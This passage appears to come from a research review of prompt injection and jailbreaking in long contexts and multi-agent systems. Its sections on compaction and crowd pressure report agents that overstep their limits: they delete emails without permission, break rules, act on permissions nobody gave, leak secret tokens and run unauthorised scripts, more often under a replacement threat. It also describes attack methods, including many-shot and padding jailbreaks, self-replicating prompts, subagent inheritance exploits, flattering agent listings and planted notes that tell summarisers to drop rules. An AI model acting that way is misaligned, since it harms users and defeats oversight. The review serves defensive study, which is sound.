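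These averages come from the paper's tables. The paper's text gives 74% for PromptLocate, which does not match the results for the individual tasks. The undefended rate of 98% in the same comparison also looks wrong for Llama-3.1-8B. It equals the average for Qwen3-8B, while the paper's own results for undefended Llama-3.1-8B average 89%. Meta SecAlign's training improved on that 89% by about 11 points.

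On real résumés, the attack succeeded every time with Meta SecAlign, compared with 42% of the time without a defence. The researchers tested only the smallest version of Meta SecAlign and warn that the 70B version may be stronger.

The older benchmarks used different tasks and attacks, so this comparison cannot show that length caused the failures. An appendix reports a better test that keeps the paper, attack and model the same and changes only how much of the paper the model receives.

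| Text supplied | No defence | SecInfer | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper, as printed in the appendix | 98% | 91% | 45% | 78% |
| Full paper, from the main results for paper review | 100% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The appendix's figures for the full paper are identical to the averages over all four tasks, so they are probably a copying error. The last row gives the main results for paper review, which show an effect of length in the same direction, but larger.

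SecInfer had already failed on the abstract alone, so length did not cause its failure. Either the task or the attack must explain why it did so much worse than on the older benchmarks. Meta SecAlign, by contrast, resisted the same attack almost perfectly on part of a paper but lost that resistance on the whole paper. PromptLocate also got worse, although the first increase, from 13% to 19%, could be chance, because with 100 documents a measured rate can be off by almost ten points either way.

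### Longer documents can weaken an attack

In some tests, attacks succeed less often when the context is longer. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-4B on seven sets of short texts and six sets of long ones. The same combination of standard tricks succeeded 85% of the time on average in the short sets and 57% in the long ones. The closest match between short and long sets is HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents, where the success rate was 70% in the short version and 33% in the long one.

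When the attack program rewrote each injection after a failure, the difference between the two context lengths nearly disappeared, and the attacks succeeded almost every time at both.

SecAlign++, a defence from the same family as Meta SecAlign, also resisted attacks fairly well. The standard tricks worked against it 4% of the time in the short sets and about 10% in the long ones. But it lowered the model's average task score on clean text from 74% to 58%.

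Differences between the attacks may explain why SecAlign++ did so much better on long documents than Meta SecAlign. Geng and colleagues used injections unrelated to the task, such as a phishing link or a fake error message. The attackers in *LongPIBench* asked a reviewer for a high rating, which a reviewer might give anyway. Attacks that blend into the task are hard to stop even in short contexts. When Geng and colleagues planted false information to change the answer to a question, SecAlign++ lowered the success rate only from 81% to 58%. Neither team varied both the context length and the similarity between the attack and the task, so their combined effect is unclear.

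### Detectors on long text

Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on the documents that GPT-5 had written. The ranges below cover the four tasks.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier, embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT classifier, known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54% to 100% | 0% to 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41% to 95% | 0% to 5% |
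| Attention Tracker | 23% to 43% | 0% to 21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% to 4% | 37% to 98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13% to 85% |

Four of the nine detectors gave every document the same label, which makes them useless here. PIShield did best, with no false positives. It missed only 13% of injections in code review, but 85% in email threads. With only 100 documents per task, its true false positive rate on any one task could still be about 3%.

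Geng and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In one set of short texts, DataSentinel barely affected the model's performance on clean inputs. In a task that asked the model to find a passage in a long text, its false alarms cut the score on clean inputs from 100% to 8%. Prompt Guard blocked all the standard attacks in the short set but none in the long task, where 59% succeeded with or without it.

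One likely reason is that these detectors classify the input as a whole. An injection of 100 tokens is half of a 200-token message but only 1% of a 10,000-token paper. The obvious remedy is to split the document into segments and check each one, so that the injection makes up a large part of the segment that contains it.

Liu and colleagues split each document into segments and treated it as malicious if the detector flagged any of them. With smaller segments, most detectors missed fewer injections but raised many more false alarms, and larger segments had the opposite effect. No detector reached a good balance at any segment size. False alarms accumulated with the number of checks, as expected from the earlier arithmetic.

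Phan and colleagues tested a detector that its developers had trained on labelled attacks. It removes the flagged text instead of rejecting the whole document. It reduced the success rate of all five fixed attacks to zero at both lengths, so detection can still work as passages grow, at least up to about 6,000 tokens.

But the detector could remove the answer along with the attack, which attack success rates alone would not show. Against the drifting conversation, the models answered only 4% to 18% of questions correctly with short passages and 20% to 26% with long ones.

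### Keeping only the relevant text

Phan and colleagues propose a defence, also called MINE, that keeps the parts of a text most relevant to the user's question and drops the rest, rather than looking for attacks. The theory is that most injections concern something other than the question.

MINE first splits the text into spans of about a sentence. A separate model turns the question and each span into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Every span starts with the same weight. In 20 small steps, the method then adjusts the weights to increase this score:

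−½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4 V

Here, s is the cosine similarity between the question and the weighted average of the spans, and V measures how widely the weighted spans scatter around that average. The first term favours spans about the user's question, and the second penalises spans that have little in common with the rest, such as a request for a shoe advertisement in a passage about architecture. MINE passes the highest-weighted spans to the model, five from a short passage and 40 from a long one, and instructs it to answer only from them.

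Both terms matter. On Llama-3.2-3B with short passages, the fixed attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the penalty for scatter and less than 1% of the time with it. The average success rate stayed between 0.4% and 1.6% across all three models and both lengths, and the long passages lowered accuracy by about three to four points.

An attacker who knew the method did better. The researchers disguised the malicious command as a sentence on the document's topic and placed one such sentence near the start and another near the end. On Llama-3.1-70B, this attack succeeded 4.8% of the time with short passages and 23.2% with long ones, while accuracy fell from 85% to 65%.

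Sandwich had improved with length against the fixed attacks, but here it got worse, with attack success rising from 16% to 40%. MINE's decline may be partly due to its larger allowance of 40 spans, which leaves more places for a hostile sentence. The allowance cannot explain Sandwich's decline, because Sandwich removes nothing.

MINE is also better suited to questions with one-sentence answers, which need little of the passage, than to reviewing a contract or a large code change, for which an agent may need almost all of it. The method is designed for ordinary prose, and the researchers say its splitting rule may work poorly on code and tables.

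### Harmful requests in long contexts

Jailbreaking studies have used longer contexts. They test whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than whether it resists injections, but they show whether training that works in a short conversation still works after a lot of other text.

Anil and colleagues described "many-shot jailbreaking" in 2024. The attacker fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks a harmful question of their own. If the model picks up the pattern, it answers that question too.

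Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested versions of this attack on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 clearly harmful requests and ran each experiment five times, with the examples in a different order each time.

When the prompt opened with a malicious instruction, attack success usually peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the context grew, and rose again near 128,000 tokens. When the opening instruction was harmless, attacks mostly failed until the context neared 128,000 tokens. The researchers also filled 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, and found that attack success depended mainly on context length and much less on the number of examples.

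On the Llama models, examples made of harmless questions and answers worked as well as harmful ones or better. So did a single harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times, and even meaningless dummy text worked. A filter that looks for harmful examples would find nothing to flag in these prompts except the final request.

Instruction training may have created part of this weakness. Before that training, Llama-3.1-8B was vulnerable to the harmful examples but resisted the harmless ones. Afterward, it resisted the harmful examples better and the harmless ones worse.

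In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler method, putting a harmful request first and following it with harmless text on a related subject, which a small model can write. Across 80 harmful requests, the padding raised attack success from 24% to 59% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 24% to 43% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral-7B, success fell slightly, from 58% to 55%. That model refused less often as the context grew but also became worse at carrying out the harmful task.

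This distinction may also matter for injection. A long context can weaken both a model's safeguards and its competence, and an attacker gains only if the safeguards weaken faster than the competence.

### Where the hostile text stands

Shah and colleagues also varied the position of the harmful request in a 20,000-token context. The request worked best at the beginning. On Llama-3.1-8B, success fell steadily as the request moved towards the end, while on Qwen2.5-7B it was lowest when the request was in the first half but not at the very start.

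Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for injections, which tended to succeed less often from the first line than from the middle or end. In code review, the attack succeeded 53% of the time from the first line, 85% from the middle and 87% from the last line. In paper review, the rates were 92%, 100% and 100%. In email threads, the rise was smaller, from 62% to about 70%, and could be due to chance. In résumés, the attack succeeded 100% of the time from every position.

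The two results may be compatible, because jailbreaks and injections work differently. A jailbreak is the user's own request, which the model has been trained to refuse. An injection competes with the user's request and often asks for something unremarkable, such as a high score. If text near the end of the context has the most influence on the answer, a harmful request placed there would be more likely to trigger a refusal, while an innocent-looking injection would be more likely to succeed.

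Shah and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own finding. In safety training, a refusal usually comes right after the harmful request, so a model gets little practice at refusing a request that appeared 20,000 tokens earlier.

However, the position of the harmful request cannot explain everything. Kim and colleagues put it at the end of every prompt, and it still succeeded more often near 128,000 tokens.

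The other proposed cause is dilution, in which a safeguard loses influence as it becomes a smaller share of the text. Liu and colleagues mention both causes and say their length test cannot separate them. The best evidence for dilution comes from the detectors, which missed fewer injections when they read the text in small segments. But the jailbreak studies have conflicting results on whether any added text can weaken a safeguard. Shah and colleagues found that random web code had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B than text related to the request, while Kim and colleagues got strong results on Llama 3.1 models with meaningless filler. The two teams used different prompts and put the request at opposite ends of the text, and either difference could explain the conflict.

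A fairly simple experiment could help separate the effects of position and dilution. Researchers could keep the context length fixed and move one guard prompt from the beginning to the end, then leave it there and add more text. If only the move changed the attack success rate, position would be the better explanation. If the added text weakened the guard prompt even when it was next to the answer, dilution would be the better explanation.

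As an agent works, a guard prompt in the system prompt gets further from the model's next action, while the newest untrusted text is always close to it. If position is the main problem, developers could have the harness repeat the user's request after every tool result.

Phan and colleagues tested such a repetition on agents that received an injection in a short tool result. Among runs in which the agent produced a valid step, the repetition lowered the injection's success rate from 97% to 12% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 99% to 34% on Qwen3-30B. But the agent failed to produce a valid step in more than a fifth of runs, compared with about 1% or less without the repetition. The repetition also gave almost no protection against the authority attack in *LongPIBench*, which succeeded 96% of the time on whole documents and 90% on abstracts alone.

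### From these tests to a million tokens

All of these experiments use contexts much shorter than the largest context windows in use. The table compares the longest contexts tested with a million-token context.

| Study | What it tested | Longest context | A million tokens is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Injection, with the same questions at two lengths | 5,837 tokens | About 170 times longer |
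| Liu and colleagues | Injection in whole documents | Tens of thousands of tokens | Roughly 10 to 100 times longer |
| Shah and colleagues | Refusal, with the request in different positions | 20,000 tokens | 50 times longer |
| Kim and colleagues | Refusal in many-shot attacks | 128,000 tokens | About 8 times longer |

Any claim about a million tokens based on these studies is therefore an extrapolation, and their results give reasons to distrust simple extrapolations. An experimenter who tested the many-shot attack only up to the middle of its range would have seen its success rate fall and might have concluded that long contexts are safer. Someone who tested Meta SecAlign on nothing longer than an abstract and two sections would have reported a 2% attack success rate and missed the defense's near-total failure on full papers.

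The choice of models also limits these findings. Most of the defence tests used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while companies run their most capable agents on much larger systems. The GPT-5.6 result shows that a recent commercial model can still follow an injected instruction in a long document. However, the researchers report no short version of the same test for that model, so it is unclear whether length made it more vulnerable.

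Even a moderate effect of context length would matter for a group of agents. If fuller contexts raised each injection's chance of success from 1% to 5%, the 200 agents in the earlier example would face a risk of about 40% instead of 9.6%. An operator who measured p only on short prompts would underestimate this risk.

The document tests also gave the model all its text at once. A working agent builds up its context over many tool calls, and its harness may replace the older part with a summary. That summary could reword or omit the guard prompt, the user's request or the injection.

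## Experiments that pass injected text between agents

The agent that first reads an injection can pass it on through a message, a summary, or a shared memory or file, but only if the model writes it there. A new subagent can receive the injection even if the model never writes it down, because the harness may automatically copy the parent agent's context and permissions to the subagent.

An injection can also outlast the session in which it arrived. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of known attacks, describes two cases where this happened.

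### The self-replicating prompt

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari described "prompt infection", in which malicious instructions pass from agent to agent through the messages they exchange. A self-replicating prompt combines instructions to do something for the attacker and to copy the whole prompt into the agent's output, where the next agent reads it and may do the same. Earlier that year, Cohen and colleagues had demonstrated a similar worm, Morris II, which spread without any user action through email agents that retrieve stored text before they write.

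Lee and Tiwari also proposed marking AI-generated text so that later agents do not carry out untrusted instructions in it, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025). McHugh and colleagues work for Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection. In a group of agents, though, almost every assignment is AI-generated text, so a subagent cannot use the mark alone to decide which ones to carry out.

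Models have since diverged in how they handle injected text. In tests from 2026, some models passed on every injection they read, while others removed them all when summarising the page.

### Where each model stopped the text

When an attack on a pair of agents fails, the first agent may have dropped the injection, or the second may have read it and ignored it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, told these cases apart by putting a canary, a random code that appears nowhere else, in every injection. They logged four stages:

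- exposed, when a tool returned the code to an agent
- persisted, when an agent wrote the code to memory
- relayed, when a second agent read it there
- executed, when the code appeared in an outgoing tool call, such as an emailed report.

The study covers 950 runs on five models, but most runs involved a single agent or no attack. In the main relay test, the first agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to shared memory. The second agent read the summary and sent a report. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang (2026) gives these results for the 76 runs without a defence.

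| Model | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every injection that reached shared memory also reached an outgoing call, so models stopped injections only when the first agent wrote its summary. The two Claude models removed the injection every time and still left a usable summary. GPT-5-mini removed it in 17 of 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek never did. With so few runs, the true share of injections that get through could be as high as 8% for the Claude models and anywhere from 5% to 36% for GPT-5-mini.

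Searching for the code detects copied text but can miss a paraphrased instruction. If a summary turned "send the report to this address" into "the client also expects a copy" and left out the code, the log would record a successful removal. The false requirement on the supplier's page in the earlier example could be missed this way. The method can also overcount attacks, because an agent that quotes the code while refusing the instruction counts as having executed it. The researchers checked 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such refusals, but their results add up to 49 successful attacks with text, so at least 27 were not checked.

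A smaller test used PDF files and mixed the models, with three runs for each pair.

| First agent | Second agent | Persisted | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-4o-mini ignored the injection when another copy of the model had written the summary, although the same pairing had failed to resist the injection every time in the web relay. When DeepSeek had written the summary, GPT-4o-mini acted on the injection every time. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek copies the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrases it into something weaker. Claude Haiku acted on the injection in two of GPT-4o-mini's three summaries, though it never put injected text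 into memory itself. They infer from this that Claude may filter injections when it writes but not when it reads.

Three runs are too few to establish that, as they acknowledge, and another of their tests is evidence against it. When they placed an injection in memory before the session began, neither Claude model acted on it in any of 40 runs. DeepSeek did not act on it in any of 24 runs either, which they attribute to greater suspicion of stored records. Yet in the web relay, DeepSeek's second agent also read the injection from memory and acted on it all eight times. For both models, the wording that reached the second agent may matter more than the channel, but the experiments did not vary the wording separately.

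If the result for summaries holds up, an operator could protect a mixed group by having a resistant model write everything that goes into shared memory, as Wang and Zhang recommend. In the web relay with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, simpler defences stopped no injections, whether used separately or together: a keyword filter on memory writes, a second model that checked outgoing queries, and markers around tool results. The paper attributes this to each defence having monitored the wrong channel. That fits the query checker, which did not check incoming text, but not the keyword filter, which inspects the memory write that carries the injection and stopped all 12 of the PDF relays it was tested on.

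As in the earlier email example, compromised agents often also completed the legitimate task. GPT-4o-mini usually acted on the injection in the step after reading it. Some DeepSeek agents finished the user's task first and carried out the attack up to 12 steps after the exposure. A monitor that checks only the first few steps after exposure would miss these late attacks.

### Requests from other agents

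A model may also respond differently to an instruction when another agent delivers it. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models complied with 100% of malicious requests from peer agents. Some of these models had resisted the identical request as a direct injection. One plausible reason is that subagents exist to carry out other agents' requests, and a subagent that distrusted all of them would be useless.

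Claude Haiku's behaviour with GPT-4o-mini's summaries is consistent with this, but agents do not pass everything on. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) put three agents running the small model Llama 3 8B in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. That agent revealed the secret in only one case, and the other two did not repeat it.

Qiao and colleagues also tested a root agent that could delegate to a file agent. They told the root agent to have the file agent ignore its instructions and return a protected system file, which failed in all five attempts. A plain request for a settings file succeeded in two of five attempts, and in all five when they falsely claimed that the file contained nothing sensitive. Five runs are too few to rule out chance, and the researchers typed these requests themselves instead of hiding them in a document.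 Still, the result suggests that a false statement of fact may work better than an order to disobey.

An attacker may not need to send a request if they can get the orchestrator to pick their agent for the job. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o and a Gemini model choose a flight-booking agent from a list in which two entries differed mainly in how positive their descriptions were. The models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time. Anyone who can add an agent to a shared directory could exploit this by giving it a flattering description.

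### What a new subagent inherits

Cai and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled one agent and examined what its subagents receive. They mainly tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for personal agents. When an OpenClaw agent starts a subagent with its own session, the subagent receives the parent's conversation history, instruction files and tool settings, and can fall back on the parent's stored logins. It also gets almost every tool, including the command line, regardless of its task.

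To test whether a main agent's behaviour carries over to its subagents, the researchers told a main agent to read out a certain file whenever someone used the word "popcorn". They then had it start a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When they used the word with the subagent, it also read out the file, including changes they had made to the file after the subagent started. No message between the agents contained the rule, so a filter on those messages would have found nothing.

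In other tests, one subagent ran a program disguised as a music file and set it to start at every login, and another shut down a sibling that was still working. Subagents also keep using their copy of the context after the parent's has changed, so an operator who deletes an injection from the main agent's context could leave it active in every existing subagent.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the attacks with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the fault lies in the framework. They give no success rates, so their results show only that each attack can work. They also planted the "popcorn" rule through an ordinary instruction, so the test does not show how often an agent would adopt such a rule from a web page.

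Cai and colleagues compared OpenClaw with two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, which start each subagent from a prompt written for its role. An injection then reaches the subagent only if the parent includes it in that prompt. Neither framework enforces this separation, and Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the two frameworks having fewer features.

They mainly propose a registry that sets each subagent's tools when it starts and checks every tool call against that list. A parent agent could not grant a subagent access that the parent lacked. They would also label the parts of the parent's memory so that a subagent inherits only what its role may see. A shared log would let subagents check whether a piece of text has since been withdrawn. They explain how each fix would have stopped their attacks but do not measure how well any of them works.

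The registry looks the most dependable because it works the same way whatever the model has read. The memory labels may do less against injection because they rank text by sensitivity, and a poisoned web page is public material that every role would normally be allowed to read. To keep the page from a child agent, the labels would also have to record where text came from.

### What survives compaction

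A long-running agent also passes text to itself through compaction. When its context nears the limit, the harness has a model summarise the older history, and the agent continues from the summary.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the *Kill-Chain Canaries* team) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to delete none until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted at 100,000 tokens. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had omitted the user's condition in 75 sessions, including 28 of those 30. The agent therefore deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the summary omitted the condition, compared with 8% of those where the summary kept it.

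On average, only 17% of such conditions survived across several compaction methods and three types of long conversation. Longer conversations lost more of them. In conversations with many tool calls, up to about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens, but the share fell as the context grew towards 100,000. The researchers built some of these conversations by joining unrelated ones, which may have made an early instruction look out of date. But in real coding sessions of about 100,000 tokens, no method kept more than 29% of the conditions.

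Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern in much shorter histories of a few thousand tokens. Seven models never broke a rule while its full text was in their context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Rules in the system prompt survived because the harness did not summarise it. The rules that were lost came from user messages, memory entries and tool outputs.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Agents running GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when they worked from GLM's own summaries and in 53% when they worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who uses one cheap model to summarise for a whole group could lose much of the benefit of running better models elsewhere.

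An attacker can also plant a note that tells the summariser to leave the rules out. With Chen's standard note, violations came to 28%, no higher than the 30% from ordinary compaction. Chen then tried several wordings on three models and kept the most effective one for each. Violations reached 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% with GLM-5.1 and 100% with DeepSeek V4. A long document without a note had already produced 40% with Claude, so the best wording added 25 points. Chen instead presents the result as a rise from zero, which was Claude's rate with the standard note. That note seems to have reduced violations by drawing Claude's attention to the rules.

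Both teams recommend storing rules outside the summary and adding them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the conditions this way, and Chen eliminated violations in the main test using about 47 tokens. But agents still broke the stored rules in 17% of runs when Chen placed a fake operator notice in the recent context that claimed to replace them.

Summaries can also contain permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) compared agents' summaries with a record of what the agents were allowed to do, in tasks without an attacker. False permissions appeared in at least 0.1% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

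In half of the 42 cases that Chu traced, the false permission came from a remark by someone without authority, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval", which the summary then treated as permission. An attacker could plant such a remark as a prompt injection. Nobody in Chu's tasks was trying to cause this error, so the rate under attack might be much higher.

These compaction studies measure lost rules and invented permissions more than whether injected commands survive. Chen's results give one clue about survival. With the true rules stored separately, a fake notice that the policy had been withdrawn led to violations in 2% of runs after it was summarized, while a fake operator notice that stayed in the recent context, outside the summary, led to violations in 17%. Compaction may have weakened the first notice, but the two also differed in wording. The web relay in *Kill-Chain Canaries*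 suggests that survival depends heavily on which model writes the summary, though that summary covered one page, not a long history.

### From one relay to a large group

A test with two agents can show that a route exists and estimate how often injected text gets through it in a single pass. At GPT-5-mini's estimated rate of 15%, the reproduction number would just pass the threshold of one if seven agents read each summary. Reaching the threshold would take 20 readers if the true rate were 5%, but only three if it were 36%. The Claude models had no failures in 40 runs, but even that does not rule out sustained spread in a group where a dozen or so agents read each summary. Those readers would also tend to fail together, because they all read the same summary, which either contains the injection or doesn't.

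This arithmetic assumes that later relays work like the first. The experiments with marked text stopped after one relay between agents, so they don't show whether an injection that one model has reworded gets past the next one more or less easily. The second agent also had no conflicting reports from other agents to weigh against the injected text, and no other agents were overwriting the shared memory. A larger group changes both conditions, and a relay rate measured between two agents can't predict the effect.

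## Experiments that vary the number of agents and their connections

Adding agents to a group usually adds links and messages too. An experimenter could isolate the effect of group size by adding agents while keeping the number of readers per agent fixed, or the effect of connections by adding links among a fixed number of agents. Existing experiments only partly separate the two effects, and most track false claims or shifts in opinion rather than injected commands.

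### From three agents to twelve

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) measures how false statements build up among agents that read one another's answers. The standard group has six agents, two each running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. They answer a factual question, read their neighbours' answers and answer again, for five rounds. In the attack tests, false claims enter in the first round. Software splits each answer into claims and checks them. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are both unsupported and wrong.

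Jamshidi then varied the group size, with and without a defence. The defence gives less weight to agents that have recently made false claims, has an outside checker examine claims, and suspends any agent whose hallucination rate passes a threshold.

| Agents | Hallucination rate | Reproduction number | Hallucination rate with defence | Reproduction number with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.89 | 5.7% | 0.68 |
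| 6 | 11.8% | 1.08 | 7.2% | 0.81 |
| 9 | 13.9% | 1.19 | 8.3% | 0.88 |
| 12 | 15.7% | 1.31 | 9.6% | 0.96 |

False claims became more common as the group grew, but the paper doesn't state how the agents in this test were connected. If every agent read all the others, the number of readers per agent rose from two to 11, and the extra links could explain the whole increase. Longer conversations had a similar effect without extra agents. Six agents that talked for ten rounds reached a hallucination rate of 16.1%, about the same as 12 agents after five rounds.

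The reproduction numbers need more caution than the hallucination rates, because Jamshidi calculated them from a formula instead of counting how many agents picked up a claim from another. The formula gives the chance that one agent adopts another's claim:

P = σ(β₁ × confidence − β₂ × disagreement + β₃ × structural influence)

The function σ converts any number to a value between zero and one, and the three β terms are weights. An agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the source is confident, the two agents already agree, and the source has an influential place in the network. The reproduction number is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, divided by the number of agents. In the published procedure, the same probability also determines whether a neighbour's answer enters an agent's context. The reproduction number therefore reflects which contacts the software allowed as well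 as how the models reacted to them. The paper also reports a reproduction number of 0.34 for a single agent, although a single agent has no other agent to pass a claim to.

False claims could also build up when the value was below one. With 12 defended agents the value was 0.96, yet hallucinations grew by 21% between the first and last rounds. The model behind the formula allows for this because agents also make new mistakes in every round. If a group carries over 80% of its existing errors each round and adds two percentage points of new ones, its error rate will climb from 2% towards 10%, even though each error eventually dies out. The defence slowed the build-up at every group size but didn't reverse it in the larger groups.

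Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It defines amplification as the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first. When one compromised agent introduced the false claims, the rate rose from 8.2% to 14.6%, an amplification of 1.78, but the paper reports 1.28. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than their exact size.

Even if the figures are right, adopting a false claim is different from obeying a command. The two can overlap, as with the false requirement on the supplier's page in the earlier example. But an agent can repeat a falsehood without doing anything harmful, and a model that accepts false trivia may still refuse to send out a contract.

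### The shape of the network

Jamshidi also kept the group at six agents and changed only the connections. In the ring, each agent exchanged answers with its immediate neighbours. In the scale-free network, a few hubs had many links and the rest had few.

| Connections among six agents | Hallucination rate | Reproduction number | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Everyone connected | 12.6% | 1.13 | 0.81 |
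| Scale-free | 13.9% | 1.21 | 0.92 |

Connections can matter even when the number of agents stays the same. An agent has one or two readers in a ring and five when everyone is connected, yet the reproduction number was only 31% higher in the fully connected network. Each link must have had less influence there. This is closer to what would happen if agents divided a fixed amount of attention among their links than if every new link added a full new chance of spread.

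The scale-free result is harder to interpret. Claims spread most in the scale-free network, even though it has fewer links than the fully connected one. Jamshidi attributes this to hubs that pass claims on to many other agents. That is plausible, but the adoption formula includes a term for structural influence, so the effect may be partly built into the calculation. Six agents are also very few for a scale-free network, in which hubs should have far more links than the other agents.

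In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026; not the *LongPIBench* team) studied where a disturbance starts. They measured how strongly agents endorsed each of 56 human values, such as social power or national security. An agent answered ten yes-or-no questions about each value, and another model scored its answers from 0 to 10. To create a disturbance, they added answers from other agents prompted to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible.

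For a single agent reading five others, the response was roughly a straight line:

agent's score = β × average score of what it read + constant

The slope β, which is unrelated to the weights in Jamshidi's formula, measures how easily others move the agent. Averaged over all 56 values, the slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B. With Qwen3-8B's average slope of 0.56, an agent would move by about 0.6 points if one of its five sources moved by five points, and by 2.8 points if all five did.

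Liu and colleagues then disturbed one agent at a time in chains, trees, stars, meshes and layered networks, all running Qwen3-8B. The final answers shifted more when the disturbed agent could reach more of the agents that produced them, and when it was near the centre. They shifted less when the disturbed agent also read many undisturbed ones, because the others' answers diluted the disturbance. A hub therefore spreads whatever it adopts, but it also reads enough other agents that one bad source may have little influence on it.

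The slope also affects how far a shift travels. In a network with five agents per layer, where every agent reads the whole previous layer, the linear model implies that a shift keeps 92% of its size after four more layers if the slope β is 0.98, 12% if β is 0.59, and less than 1% if β is 0.28. The researchers tested three values with these slopes and found the same order. The shift persisted at the highest slope and faded within the early rounds at the lowest.

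This averaging may not apply to an injected command, because an agent that reads four clean reports and one injection either follows the instruction or doesn't. Each extra source gives an attacker another chance to hijack the agent if one exposure is enough, but extra sources may protect the agent if it weighs the instruction against its other reports. An experiment could test which happens by giving an orchestrator one poisoned report and varying the number of clean ones, but neither Jamshidi nor Liu and colleagues did so.

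The closest test in *ValueFlow* used planner, drafter and reviser agents that worked on a text in sequence. Only the planner received an instruction favouring a certain value. By the end of the chain, the instruction's effect had shrunk by at most 0.11 points on a rating scale. It may have shrunk so little because the drafter and reviser had no group of undisturbed peers to dilute it.

The number of compromised agents doesn't reliably predict the damage when their positions differ. In Jamshidi's attack tests, two coordinated agents produced a hallucination rate of 9.7%, one compromised agent produced 12.8%, and a corrupted checker produced 16.4%. But the attacks also differed in volume, from 2,185 false claims for the coordinated pair to 3,140 for the checker, and the hallucination rate rose with volume, so a fair comparison of positions would need equal volumes.

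### Pressure from a crowd

A group of agents can also influence a single agent by acting together. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports a test by the company AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each agent held a secret token that it was explicitly told not to share. A forum of 24 other AI agents had the solution, but its members wanted the token and required the coding agent to run an installation script first.

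Over 181 trials, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. The harmful requests came from other agents' forum posts, so this was indirect prompt injection.

According to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the researchers tested nine models, and most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, so its true failure rate is probably below about 6%. Content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a full score. The 15% average therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose.

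AE Studio always used 24 forum agents, so the test can't show whether a larger crowd is more persuasive or whether one agent making the same offer would have worked as well. Neither account says whether the ordinary forum also demanded the token and the script. If it didn't, part of the difference may arise because agents rarely give away secrets unless asked.

Agents also ran the script more often when the researchers told them that failure would lead to their replacement: 34% did so, compared with 19% without the threat. In another 49 runs, the researchers did not mention the forum. HeadTopics reports that 80% of those agents still opened it and 59% signed up, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

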